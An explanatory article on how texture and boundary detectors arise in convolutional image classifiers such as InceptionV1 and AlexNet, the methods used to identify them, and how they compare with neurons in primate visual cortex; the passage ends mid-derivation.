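# Texture and Boundary Selectivity in Convolutional Image Classifiers, and How It Compares with Visual Cortex

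## What does it mean for a unit to be selective for texture or for boundaries?

A convolutional image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a photograph and produces a label, such as "hummingbird" or "microphone". It computes the label using thousands of small computing elements, called units. Each unit produces a number, its response, which is high for some image patches and low or zero for most others. Some units respond most to textures, such as fur, gravel or woven cloth, and others respond most to boundaries between objects. Units develop this selectivity during training, while an algorithm adjusts the network until it labels example photographs correctly, and engineers don't specify it. Neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys and humans appear to be selective in similar ways, and neuroscientists use the networks as models of those neurons.

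Labels like "texture unit" and "boundary detector" are easier to assign than to check. In *Zoom In*, an essay on reading a network's algorithms from its connections, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) remark that people who argue over what classifiers learn lack clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that correlates closely with the object. For example, a unit that responds to every dog in a set of photographs may be responding to dogs or only to fur, and we can't tell which from the photographs alone.

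### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides filters over these grids. Each filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products.

Suppose a filter is three pixels wide and three high, with weights of −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right. It multiplies each weight by the value of the pixel beneath it and adds the results. The sum is 3 where the left column of the patch is black (0) and the right column is white (1), and −3 where the two are swapped. On a uniform patch the sum is 0, whatever the brightness. The filter therefore detects vertical edges, and the sign of the sum shows which side is brighter.

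Next comes rectification, which replaces every negative sum with zero. For a unit *k* at position (*x*, *y*), the two steps together are

r_k(x, y) = max(0, b_k + Σ w_k(i, j, c) · a(x+i, y+j, c))

where *a* is the input to the layer, *w* the weights, *b* a constant, *c* runs over the input grids and *i*, *j* over the positions inside the filter. Rectification discards the white-to-black edge in the example, so another filter with the opposite weights has to pick it up. In the first layer of these networks, oriented filters do almost always come in such pairs.

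Many layers then apply pooling. *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* (Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz, 2020) describes the usual version, max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small window, usually two by two or three by three positions. This shrinks the grid of responses and makes small shifts of the image matter less. The next layer applies its own filters to the pooled responses, so its units can combine several edges into a corner or a hatched pattern. Each step also enlarges the receptive field, the part of the image that can affect a unit's response. One or more final layers combine evidence from the whole image into a score for each class, and the highest score decides the label.

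A filter applies the same weights at every position, which is called weight sharing. Its responses form a map, called a channel, and the same pattern drives the channel wherever it appears in the image. Researchers therefore treat a channel as one unit repeated across the image, and usually study it at a single central position.

Treating a whole channel as one unit is convenient, but it fits the brain less well. A cortical neuron covers one place in the visual field, and neighbouring neurons need not share its preferences. Laskar and colleagues instead took the central two-by-two block of positions in each channel and counted each position as a separate model neuron. They then drew 103 of these at random to match the number of neurons in the V2 recordings they were comparing against.

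### Two networks and four visual areas

Most of the unit-by-unit work concerns two networks and dates from 2017 to 2021. AlexNet, from 2012, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), the reprint of the original paper, reports that the network was trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and that its five best guesses did not include the right label on 17.0% of test images. The paper gives its size as 650,000 neurons, counting every position separately, but its convolutional layers have only 1,376 channels.

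InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is a 22-layer network that Google researchers published in 2014. Its repeated modules apply filters of several sizes in parallel to the same input, and use filters one pixel wide to reduce the number of channels in between. Its first five layers (conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b) hold 1,056 units. The earliest are simple oriented filters, and later ones include boundary detectors and crude detectors for very small heads. Both networks are small and old by current standards, which is part of their appeal because a person can look at every unit in the early layers.

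On the biological side, the comparison is with the ventral visual stream, the chain of areas in the primate brain that supports object recognition.

- V1, the primary visual cortex, holds neurons that respond to edges and bars of a particular orientation at a particular place.
- V2 neurons also respond more to synthetic textures that imitate photographed ones than to noise with the same mix of fine and coarse detail, a difference that V1 neurons barely show.
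- V4 neurons respond to pieces of shape, such as a convex curve on one side of an object, and many respond to texture as well.
- IT, the inferotemporal cortex, holds neurons that respond to complex shapes and whole objects, faces among them, over a range of positions and sizes.

Laskar and colleagues start by pairing a network's first layer with V1, its second with V2, and so on. They warn, however, that network architecture matches cortex only very loosely and that approximating V2 may take more than two layers.

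### Texture as local correlation

A texture is an image region whose statistics stay roughly the same across it, whatever the exact position of its elements. If the pebbles in a photograph of gravel were shuffled, nearly every pixel would change, but it would still look like the same gravel. *Human Texture Vision as Multi-Order Spectral Analysis* states that people perceive a texture from how its features are distributed over the region, without information about where each feature lies.

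Bela Julesz gave the classic account of which statistics matter for telling textures apart. First-order statistics record how often each brightness occurs. Second-order statistics record how often two brightness values occur together at a given distance and direction, and third-order statistics do the same for triples of points. Julesz (1981), in *Textons, the elements of texture perception, and their interactions*, drew on research with pairs of textures that have identical second-order statistics. He concluded that people cannot, at a glance, compute third- or higher-order statistics over a whole texture. When they do tell such a pair apart, they rely on a few conspicuous local features, which he named textons. *Textons, The Fundamental Elements in Preattentive Vision and Perception of Textures* (1983) limits the claim to a quick look with no further effort or analysis. Julesz thought of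 textons as elongated blobs of specific widths and orientations, according to the survey *Colour and Texture Descriptors for Visual Recognition*, but he gave no procedure for computing them from an image.

Local correlations are easiest to understand in black-and-white images. In *Rat sensitivity to multipoint statistics is predicted by efficient coding*, researchers trained rats to tell structured black-and-white textures from pure noise. They built each texture by choosing a tile of one to four pixels and controlling how often it contained an even number of white pixels. If the tile is two pixels side by side and every placement contains an even number of white pixels, the two pixels always match, so each row of the image is solid black or solid white. If every placement contains an odd number, black and white alternate along each row. In noise, even and odd placements are equally common.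 A rule about two neighbouring pixels can therefore determine whether the whole image looks striped, chequered or like static. *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex*, a review, notes that researchers often presume that V1 is mostly sensitive to first- and second-order statistics like these, and that selectivity for shapes and textures develops later in the visual pathway.

Later work replaced pixels with the responses of filters. In the version built on classifiers, the computation takes two channels *i* and *j* of a layer, multiplies their responses at each position *m*, and adds up the products:

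G_ij = Σ_m F_im · F_jm

The sum is large when both channels tend to respond strongly at the same places, but it doesn't record where those places are. The Gram matrix is the table of these sums for all pairs of channels. An algorithm can start from noise and adjust the pixels until the image's Gram matrices match those of a gravel photograph. This produces a new image of gravel with the pebbles in different places.

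There is decent evidence that correlations between filters come close to what people mean by "texture". In *Textures vs Non-Textures*, a study of 500 natural images, people's ratings of how texture-like each image was very closely matched how well the Portilla-Simoncelli method could reproduce it. That method matches a fixed list of filter statistics, including correlations across orientations and scales.

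The correlations between a classifier's own features only partly match the way people categorize textures. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) computed Gram matrices, which record these correlations, for 5,640 texture images that people had sorted into 47 classes such as "striped" and "woven". They used an algorithm to group the images by their matrices, then measured how much information the groups gave about the human classes. The best of twelve networks reached about 2.7 bits, where perfect agreement would have given about 5.5. A network can therefore hold many texture statistics without grouping textures as people do. Networks that scored better as models of the visual system did not do better on texture (the correlation with the overall score was −0.13). However, with only twelve networks,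 a correlation would need to reach nearly 0.6 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link.

### Edges, contours and boundaries

Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark alternations within a given distance. Fine detail has a high spatial frequency and broad shading has a low one. Blur removes high frequencies first, so in a photograph of a sharply focused wren in front of an out-of-focus hedge, the wren has more high-frequency detail than the hedge.

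An edge is a local change in brightness or colour. A contour is a longer line that a viewer can trace. Martin, Fowlkes and Malik (2004), in *Learning to Detect Natural Image Boundaries*, define a boundary as a contour that marks a change in "pixel ownership", such as the line where the wren's pixels meet the hedge's. Some boundaries show up only as a change of texture, while average brightness and colour stay the same. In the photograph, edges, contours, boundaries and texture changes do not always coincide.

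| Place in the photograph | Edge | Contour | Object boundary | Defined only by texture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One dark bar on a wing feather | yes | no | no | no |
| The pale stripe above the eye | yes | yes | no | no |
| The pale throat against dark leaves | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The brown back against equally brown hedge | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Barred flank meeting a plain patch of the same average brown | no | yes | no | yes |

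(The "edge" column asks whether brightness or colour changes across the line as a whole. The feathers have small edges of their own in every row.)

Martin and colleagues show that the Canny detector, a standard edge finder, responds throughout textured regions, which contain many edges but no boundary. It also misses the border between two textures of similar brightness. Their own program draws a small disc around each point, cuts it in half, and compares the halves for brightness, colour and the distribution of filter responses. A large difference in any of these is evidence for a boundary along the cut. They found that a simple weighted sum of the cues worked well enough, but that the texture cue was necessary.

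The programs were scored against boundaries that people had drawn by hand. People did not fully agree with each other, so there is no exact standard for what counts as an object boundary. The median person scored 0.80 against the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Shadows and reflections produce edges where no surface ends, and *Distinguishing shadows from surface boundaries using local achromatic cues* starts from this problem. Conversely, two surfaces can differ visibly in average brightness without any sharp step where they meet, as DiMattina and Baker (2021) point out in *Segmenting surface boundaries using luminance cues*.

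A border defined by texture need not be an object boundary either, as the wren's flank shows. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and coarse or blurred content on the other, so they might respond there as well as along the bird's back. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports one that responds where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen.

### Selectivity, invariance and use

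A unit's selectivity is what drives it, and its invariance is which changes to the image leave its response unchanged. A description of a unit needs both. For example, according to *Curve Detectors*, each curve detector in InceptionV1 prefers curves at one orientation and responds less and less as the curve turns away from it, while brightness, colour and texture make little difference. Testing such a unit only with black curves on white paper would show which orientation it prefers, but not how little those other properties affect it.

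Selectivity for texture or boundaries depends as much on which changes leave a unit's response intact as on what the unit responds to. If texture is what stays the same when pebbles are rearranged, a texture unit must keep responding when they move. A unit that responds to one photograph of gravel but stops responding when the stones are rearranged prefers a particular arrangement of edges. Similarly, a boundary unit should respond to a wren's outline both at the pale throat, where brightness marks the boundary, and along the brown back, where texture marks it. A unit that responds only at the throat is better described as an edge detector.

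Pooling makes a network partly invariant to position. Networks can also gain invariance by combining units. Olah and colleagues describe an example in InceptionV1, where separate units detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and a later unit combines them to respond to either.

A unit's selectivity does not show whether the network uses it. Olah and colleagues call a later unit that relies on an earlier one its client, so a circle detector is a client of curve detectors. Large weights between two units show that the earlier one can influence the later one, but not that the final label would change without it. To find that out, researchers have to silence the earlier unit and compare the labels. This matters for claims of texture bias, a classifier's tendency to label images by texture rather than shape when the two point to different classes. Because these claims are about labels,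 finding texture-selective units cannot establish them, however many there are.

Many units do not have the single preference that the discussion so far has assumed. Olah and colleagues found a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They call such units polysemantic, and they argue that this one is not detecting some subtle feature that cats and cars share. Elsewhere in the same network, a unit that responds to cars feeds into several units in the next layer that mostly respond to dogs. They suggest that this lets the network use fewer units, and that it does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. This is plausible, though they offer it as a belief and not as a tested result. Dreyer (2024), in *PURE*, proposes a method for splitting polysemantic units into purer features by tracing the connections that feed them. Without such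 a split, a unit's label is only as reliable as the range of images used to test it. Someone who tests a dog-and-car unit with textures alone may well label it a fur unit and miss its response to cars.

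## How are texture and boundary units found?

Researchers usually start with the images that activate a unit most strongly, guess what those images have in common, and then check the guess with other methods. Neuroscientists use much the same approach, showing a cell many images and recording its responses. With a network, researchers can also read every weight and test the same unit on millions of images.

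### Strongest examples from a set of photographs

The simplest method is to run a large set of photographs through the network, record a unit's response at every position, and look at the patches with the highest responses. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows such patches for one unit in the layer mixed3a. Many show a sharply focused object in front of a blurred background, such as a hummingbird's head feathers or the latticework of a microphone. These patches suggest a boundary unit, but the unit also responds to the lettering of a watermark, where no object ends. Because of cases like this, the article concludes that high-low frequency detectors are not the same as boundary detectors.

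The images that most strongly activate a unit can mislead when two things tend to occur together. For example, many of the top photographs for one curve detector in mixed3b show clocks, so someone who saw only those might conclude that the unit detects clocks. A unit may also respond moderately to something that never appears among its top images. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) addresses this by choosing images at random from ten equal intervals between zero and the unit's highest response.

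### Feature visualization

Feature visualization generates an image instead of searching for one. The algorithm starts from random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the unit's response, adjusts the pixels to increase the response, and repeats. A pattern appears in the finished image because it increased the response, which is a kind of causal evidence that photographs can't provide. A photograph of a clock contains hands and numerals as well as a curved rim, so a unit's response to it doesn't show which of these features caused the response. The optimized images for the unit that responds to clocks always contain curves.

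Restarting the optimization from different noise usually produces much the same image, so a unit's second preference could stay hidden. Researchers therefore optimize a batch of images together to drive the unit, and add a diversity term that rewards the images for differing from each other. For the high-low frequency detectors, the patterns vary across the batch, but every image contrasts fine detail with coarse detail. The appendix to *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article, describes units in later layers that react to several unrelated concepts, and one that responds to both satellite dishes and sombreros. It recommends checking diverse visualizations and dataset examples together.

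Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well synthetic images help people predict what activates a channel in InceptionV1. They showed people reference images for a channel and asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. People chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. They also answered faster with photographs. Synthetic images are therefore informative, but a few good photographs seem to be more so. The task was fairly easy, since each pair contained one of the photographs that activated the channel most and one of those that activated it least.

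Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, raise a more serious objection. They altered standard networks so that the visualizations showed pictures unrelated to what the units respond to in photographs. The networks still classified photographs almost as accurately as before (InceptionV1's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.7%). The networks researchers normally study probably haven't been tampered with, so a second test, on unaltered networks, matters more here. They compared the units that respond to a visualization for "cat", say, with those that respond to real photographs of cats, and found that the two sets largely differed. A visualization may therefore show something that can drive a unit without showing what drives it in practice.

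That test started from class units at the end of a network. A texture unit in the third layer has only two layers before it, so there are fewer ways for the visualization and the photographs to activate it through different paths. The problem may therefore be smaller for early texture and boundary units, though this is a guess.

### Projecting a response back onto the image

A unit's response to an image patch is a single number, so it doesn't show which part of the patch produced it. Projection methods work backwards from the response to estimate how much each pixel or earlier unit contributed.

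It is simple to calculate how much one unit contributes to another in the next layer. Before rectification, a unit's response is a weighted sum of the earlier units' responses, so each earlier unit contributes its own response multiplied by its weight. Researchers studying curve detectors calculated these contributions for individual photographs and drew them using feature visualization. The drawings showed that curves in the photographs caused the detectors to respond. They also revealed faint curves in many photographs that a person had labelled as having none.

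Projecting a response all the way back to the pixels is less dependable. The resulting saliency maps highlight the regions that influenced the response, but Geirhos and colleagues note that many methods for making them failed simple sanity checks. A map can also look convincing just because it traces outlines a viewer would have picked out anyway. Even an accurate map explains only one response to one image.

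### Synthetic images

With drawn images, a researcher can change one property at a time and plot the unit's response as a tuning curve. Researchers tested high-low frequency detectors using images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. They rotated the images and varied the ratio between the two spatial frequencies. Each detector responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the detectors covered all 360 degrees.

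Researchers can also use simple stimuli to search a whole network for one kind of unit. Entezari and Bair (2019) showed a network blurred shapes from an earlier experiment on V4 neurons. They found blur-selective units at every level, including "blur-contrast boundary" units, which respond best to a boundary between a sharp region and a blurred one. The description of these units is similar to that of high-low frequency detectors, which researchers studying InceptionV1 found while working systematically through its early layers and had described by 2020. Because two different methods led to similar descriptions, it is less likely that either method produced its result by accident.

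Tuning curves cover only the properties that someone thought to vary. They can also be jagged. For curve detectors, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature moved the response by several standard deviations, so a few drawings might not show the curve's overall shape.

### Reading the weights

The last method examines the network's weights and does not depend on test images. A researcher lists the earlier units with the largest weights into a unit, notes where in the filter those weights lie, and does the same for the units it feeds. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, sets out this approach. *Curve Circuits* follows the connections for the curve detectors and explains how the network builds them from lines and edges. As a check, the researchers made an artificial version of the circuit by hand, and it reproduced curve detection. This is unusually strong support for the explanation,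 because a mistaken account of the weights would probably not have produced a working detector.

The reading depends on correct labels for the earlier units. If a researcher mistakes a texture unit for an edge unit, every later unit that uses it will look more like an edge or boundary unit than it is. Researchers who follow weights across several layers usually ignore rectification to simplify the task, which adds another source of error. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* does this and acknowledges that it is not a great approximation to the network's behaviour.

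### Network Dissection

All of these methods need a person to look at each unit. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling. They assembled a collection of images called Broden, in which labels mark the pixels that belong to scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. The method treats each unit as if it were a program for marking one of these concepts, and scores how well it does:

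1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's response at each position, which gives one activation map per image.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and keep the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare these pixels with the pixels that carry a given label, such as "cat" or "woven".
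5. Divide the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one of them, after adding up each count over the images. The result is the intersection over union, or IoU.

In symbols, with M_k for the pixels where unit *k* is above its threshold and L_c for the pixels labelled with concept *c*,

IoU_k,c = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

The IoU sums include only images that have a label in the concept's category. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if their IoU is above 0.04. If it passes for several concepts, its label is the one with the highest IoU.

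Suppose a cat covers 30 pixels of one image, and the unit is above its threshold at 12 pixels, 8 of them on the cat. The intersection is 8 and the union is 30 + 12 − 8 = 34. A second image has no cat, and the unit is above its threshold at 6 pixels, which adds 0 to the intersection and 6 to the union. The IoU for "cat" over both images is 8 / (34 + 6) = 0.20, far above the cut-off.

Suppose the image is shown to a pure boundary unit instead of this unit. The boundary unit passes its threshold at 6 pixels along the cat's outline, 3 of them on the cat's side, and does the same along the dog's outline. Its IoU for "cat" is 3 / (33 + 6), or about 0.08, so it counts as a cat detector. If the dog covers 50 pixels, the IoU for "dog" is 3 / (53 + 6), or about 0.05. The unit responds the same way to both animals, and "cat" scores higher only because the cat is smaller. With thousands of images, responses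 to other objects would lower both scores, but the unit could still keep a weak object label.

Broden has no category for boundaries, so a boundary unit can only get a wrong label or none. It has 47 texture classes, but each texture label covers a whole image. If a unit passes its threshold at 10 of the 100 pixels in a picture of woven cloth, its score for that picture is 0.10, even though all of its responses fall on the right texture. A texture unit that responds sparsely will therefore score low however selective it is.

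Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if its concept is missing from Broden. This effect appears in the results their laboratory, MIT CSAIL, published for AlexNet's first layer, where only 13 of the 96 units got a label. Five of those were labeled "veined", and one was labeled "sky" with an IoU of 0.06. A first-layer filter covers too small a patch to recognize sky, so it is more likely to be responding to a plain or bluish area.

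Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels on a version of AlexNet trained to recognize places. They tested only units for which people had already agreed on a description. In the first layer, people accepted 37% of the automatic labels, compared with 82% of the labels that other people had written. In the fifth layer, the figures were 71% and 91%. The method is therefore weakest in the early layers, where simple textures and edges are most common. Even a texture label that fits may not be the only reasonable one. For example, people described one fourth-layer unit as a window detector, while its automatic label was "chequered".

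Chris Olah's team at OpenAI ran into the same difficulty while sorting InceptionV1's early units by hand. They complained that many units in mixed3b looked like boundary, curve or eye detectors, but Network Dissection had weakly matched them to something else, often an object that such an early layer was unlikely to be able to detect. One unit correlated best with "cat" but seemed to detect whiskers pointing left. Broden's labels couldn't specify the direction because Bau and colleagues had merged those that differed only in words like "left" and "top".

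Bau and colleagues published an updated method in 2020 and also tested the causal role of units, so these criticisms apply to the original version.

### A hand-made catalogue of early units

Olah's team sorted every unit in InceptionV1's first five layers into families, such as a set of units that detect the same pattern at different orientations. They used feature visualizations, dataset examples, and the weights into and out of each unit. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter summary of the catalogue, puts 85% of the first layer in just two families, oriented lines and contrasting colours, and counts over a dozen families by the fifth layer. The texture and boundary families develop side by side:

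| Layer | Texture units | Units that respond to lines, shapes or boundaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| conv2d0 | – | Oriented edge filters |
| conv2d1 | – | Edge units that tolerate small shifts and a swap of light and dark |
| conv2d2 | Hatching, fine texture and coarse texture | Lines (about a quarter of the layer), tiny curves and corners, and a few units that prefer different textures on their two sides |
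| mixed3a | Early fur units | Curves, triangles and fifteen high-low frequency detectors |
| mixed3b | Units for fur that parts in a particular direction | Object boundary detectors, larger curves, spirals and bumps |

The team classed the boundary detectors in mixed3b separately from edge and curve detectors, which they resemble at first glance, for two reasons. The boundary detectors combine several cues, including colour changes and input from the high-low frequency detectors, and they respond mostly the same way when the two sides of the boundary are swapped.

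The team called the catalogue's families ad hoc and suspected that some were real while others were categories of convenience or low-confidence guesses. They studied a few units for months, but many for only a few minutes. In mixed3b, many units had no simple description, including some that seemed to be a step towards detecting an animal's body part but still responded to many other things. The catalogue is a good place to look for candidate texture and boundary units, but a count of either kind taken from it depends partly on the team's judgement, and another team might well group the units differently.

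### What a strong case for one label needs

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b received the most thorough treatment. The researchers who studied them separated three claims that people often run together when they say that a unit detects something:

- **Causality:** the unit responds to the feature itself, and not to something that tends to appear with it.
- **Generality:** it responds to the feature in many forms, here to curves of different sizes, colours and textures.
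- **Purity:** it has no other important preference.

To test whether curves cause the units to respond, the researchers used feature visualization and traced responses back to curves in photographs. To test whether the units respond to curves in general, they drew curves of many radii and orientations, filled some in and changed their colours. They also drew angles to check whether the units simply respond to any shape with a suitable orientation. The units did respond to angles, but they responded more strongly as the researchers rounded the corners into curves.

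Purity was harder to establish. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 image patches into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and patches with no curve, without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to each. Patches that drew a strong response nearly always contained a suitable curve. But strong responses are rare, and the unit responded weakly or not at all to most of the patches he labelled as curves. The researchers attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves.

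They then weighted each response level by how often it occurs, to estimate how much each kind of image contributes to the unit's total output. Curves and imperfect curves contributed 55%. Some of the rest came from faint curves that the labeller had missed, but it isn't clear how much. There is good evidence that a strong response indicates a curve, but much weaker evidence that the unit responds whenever a curve is present.

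The researchers had expected to finish in a week, but it took them months. A boundary unit would need at least as much work. Someone would have to test it on boundaries marked by only one of brightness, colour, texture or blur to show that it responds to boundaries in general. They would also have to rule out responses to edges within a surface, such as the strands of an animal's coat, to show that it responds only to boundaries. Unit 376 in mixed3b shows why the second test is needed. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* lists it as an object boundary detector, but Gorton found that it prefers boundaries with fur on one side.

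### Are single units the right things to label?

Unit 376 may help represent two different features. If a network has more features to represent than it has units, it can represent each feature as a pattern across several units, so that each unit contributes to several features. Researchers call this superposition. It would explain many polysemantic units, and would mean that some features have no dedicated unit to find.

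Bau and colleagues provide some evidence in favour of studying single units. They replaced the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a place-recognizing AlexNet with random mixtures that preserved all the information, so the network could classify exactly as well from them. Network Dissection found 80% fewer distinct concepts in the mixtures. Individual units are therefore much easier to label than random combinations, though well-chosen combinations might be easier still.

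Sparse autoencoders are a way to search for such combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a layer's responses from a longer list of features, with a penalty that keeps most of the features at zero for any one image position. If **x** is the list of unit responses at a position, the autoencoder finds

**x** ≈ **b** + Σ f_i(**x**) **d**_i

where **b** is a constant, **d**_i is the pattern across units that represents feature *i*, and f_i(**x**) is the strength of that feature at that position. Gorton trained autoencoders on InceptionV1's first five layers, with up to eight times as many features as units.

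The autoencoder appeared to split unit 376 into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific boundary feature at the same orientation. A unit in conv2d1 that Olah's team could not classify separated into brightness gradient, colour contrast and edge features. Gorton also found curve features at orientations where the known curve detectors left gaps. This suggests that searching through individual units would undercount the features in a family, and the same could well be true for boundaries and textures.

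But the features also depend on how the researcher sets up the autoencoder. Olah's team had found a unit that responds to curves in two very different directions. Gorton's autoencoder divided it into two single-curve features and a third that still responded to both directions. With a stronger penalty, the third feature shrank and the single-curve features grew, which suggests that the third was at least partly a product of the settings. Gorton calls the work a very early report and offers examples without a systematic count. For mixed3b, the main results came from one of the layer's parallel branches. A later run on the whole layer showed many features spread across several branches, so the first search must have missed some.

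*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) later examines deeper layers of the same network, the middle layers mixed4a to mixed4e, to find which kinds of feature collect in which branch. It uses k-sparse autoencoders, which limit how many features can be active at once, because ordinary sparse autoencoders can end up with many features that never respond. In one very large example, only 12 million of 34 million features were in use.

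It is still an open question whether autoencoder features should replace units. In language models, recent experiments found circuits of ordinary units that were as sparse and as faithful to the model's behaviour as circuits of autoencoder features, but only when researchers measured the units at the right stage of the layer. Units also remain useful for comparisons with the brain, because electrodes record from individual neurons, which may be just as mixed as the network's units. Comparing those neurons with features that an autoencoder has already separated could make the network look tidier than the cortex only because of the extra processing.

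## How does a network build a boundary detector?

Single units may not be the ideal things to label, but in the early layers of InceptionV1 they are good enough to trace one computation from the pixels to a boundary detector. That detector, unit 345 in mixed3b, responds to vertical boundaries. High-low frequency detectors, which respond to a change from fine detail to coarse, strongly excite it from one layer earlier. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, by Schubert, Voss and colleagues, is the main account of how the network builds these detectors and what it uses them for. The researchers had not expected to find them, but were not surprised by the network having curve detectors, which neuroscientists had already found in animal visual cortex.

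### From edges to textures

After rectification, an oriented filter in the first layer, conv2d0, responds to an edge only if the light side falls on its positive weights. Its response also depends on the exact position of the edge, because a shift of a few pixels can move the light side onto the negative weights.

Units in conv2d1 remove much of this dependence by adding up several oriented filters. Suppose a unit adds the responses of the three-by-three filter described earlier, which has −1 in its left column and +1 in its right, and a second filter with the opposite signs. A black-to-white edge produces responses of 3 and 0, and a white-to-black edge produces 0 and 3, so the unit gives 3 in both cases. Without rectification, the two responses would be 3 and −3, and the unit would give 0 for every edge. Adding filters with light and dark bands in slightly different places also makes the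 unit tolerate small shifts. Researchers call these units "complex" after the complex cells of V1, which tolerate the same changes.

Filters in conv2d1 are only one position wide, so its units can merge oriented filters but cannot arrange them into a larger pattern. Units in conv2d2 can, because their filters are three positions wide. The high-low frequency detectors are built from conv2d2 units that respond to fine or coarse texture across their whole receptive field.

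### Fine texture on one side, coarse on the other

Each of the fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a responds when detail changes from fine to coarse in one direction. This direction selectivity could arise in at least two ways. A few conv2d2 units already prefer different textures on their two sides, so a detector could combine several of these along a line. Or it could combine texture units that have no direction, with positive weights on one side of its filter and negative weights on the other.

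The weights are evidence for the second arrangement. Most of the large weights into unit 110 in mixed3a fall into two groups, one positive on the left and negative on the right, and the other the reverse. Schubert and colleagues found the same two groups of conv2d2 units in the other detectors, and only the spatial pattern of the weights differed. One group generally responds to fine textures and the other to coarse ones.

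They also examined a unit that might have contradicted this account. Unit 181 in conv2d2 prefers different textures on its two sides, so it already has a direction. If unit 70 in mixed3a used that direction, its weights from unit 181 should form a positive stripe down the middle of the filter. The weights instead follow the fine-texture pattern, with perhaps a slight positive bias overall, so the network seems to use unit 181 as further evidence of fine detail. This is only one unit, but it is one of the few whose direction unit 70 could have used.

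Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe the result as an "invariant→equivariant" circuit. The texture units are roughly invariant to rotation, which means that turning the image hardly changes their responses. The detectors are equivariant: turning the image moves the response from one detector to another. In symbols,

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

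where *x* is the image, *f*(*x*) the list of detector responses and *g* a rotation. On the left, *g* turns the image, and on the right it reorders the list. The same weight pattern, turned to different angles, produces the whole family. A reader who understands one detector therefore understands the others to a good approximation, although Olah and colleagues warn that a unit in such a family may be wired slightly differently from the rest.

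### Reducing the weights to two factors

Sorting weights into groups by eye is risky because a person looking for two groups can usually find them. With 192 channels in conv2d2 and a 3×3 filter, a single detector has 1,728 weights. Schubert and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to check whether these weights could be described much more briefly.

The method approximates each detector's weights as the sum of two products:

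W_d(p, c) ≈ S_d,1(p) · C_1(c) + S_d,2(p) · C_2(c)

Here *d* is the detector, *p* a position in its filter and *c* a conv2d2 channel. Each channel factor *C* is a list of one number per conv2d2 channel, and all the detectors share the same two lists. Each spatial factor *S* is a small map of where a detector uses one of the lists, and how strongly. The algorithm adjusts the lists and maps until the two sides of the equation are as close as possible. Researchers call this version one-sided because the entries in *C* must be zero or positive, while those in *S* can also be negative.

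Suppose there are only four conv2d2 units, two for fine texture and two for coarse, and two detectors that divide the image into a left and a right half:

| Unit in conv2d2 | A, left | A, right | B, left | B, right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine 1 | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Fine 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Coarse 1 | −2 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Coarse 2 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The first channel factor, (2, 1, 0, 0), is a weighted mixture of the fine units, and the second, (0, 0, 2, 1), is a weighted mixture of the coarse ones. Detector A's spatial factors are +1 on the left and −1 on the right for fine texture, and the reverse for coarse. Detector B has the same channel factors but the opposite spatial signs. The two channel factors and these signs reproduce all sixteen weights exactly.

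Without the rule against negative channel entries, the single list (2, 1, −2, −1) would reproduce the whole table, because the detectors use the fine and coarse units in exactly opposite ways. The real spatial factors are also very close to symmetric. So the method is part of the reason there are two factors rather than one, and it would be just as accurate to say that the detectors compute one quantity, fine minus coarse, and compare it across space.

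In InceptionV1, the algorithm produced one high-frequency factor and one low-frequency factor. No single unit dominates either factor. The five largest entries range from 0.93 to 0.55 in the high-frequency factor and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the low-frequency factor. Tracing the weights back another layer, to conv2d1, gave a similar pair, so the network has already begun to separate high from low frequencies there.

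Schubert and colleagues checked whether the factors were named correctly by showing the network synthetic textures, each with a single spatial frequency, at many orientations. The high-frequency factor responded to fine patterns and the low-frequency factor to coarse ones, and neither depended much on orientation. Because this test measures the responses of the conv2d2 units, it does not rely on interpreting the weights correctly. The high-frequency factor also responded slightly to bright greens and magentas, which might be why feature visualizations of the detectors show those colours on the fine side.

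The article doesn't report how much of the detectors' weights the two factors account for. That number would show how much the short description leaves out.

### A small detector with weights of plus and minus one

Let H be the response of the high-frequency factor in one half of the image and L the response of the low-frequency factor. Set H to 1 where there is fine detail and to 0 elsewhere, and set L to 1 where there is coarse detail and to 0 elsewhere. The two detectors are then

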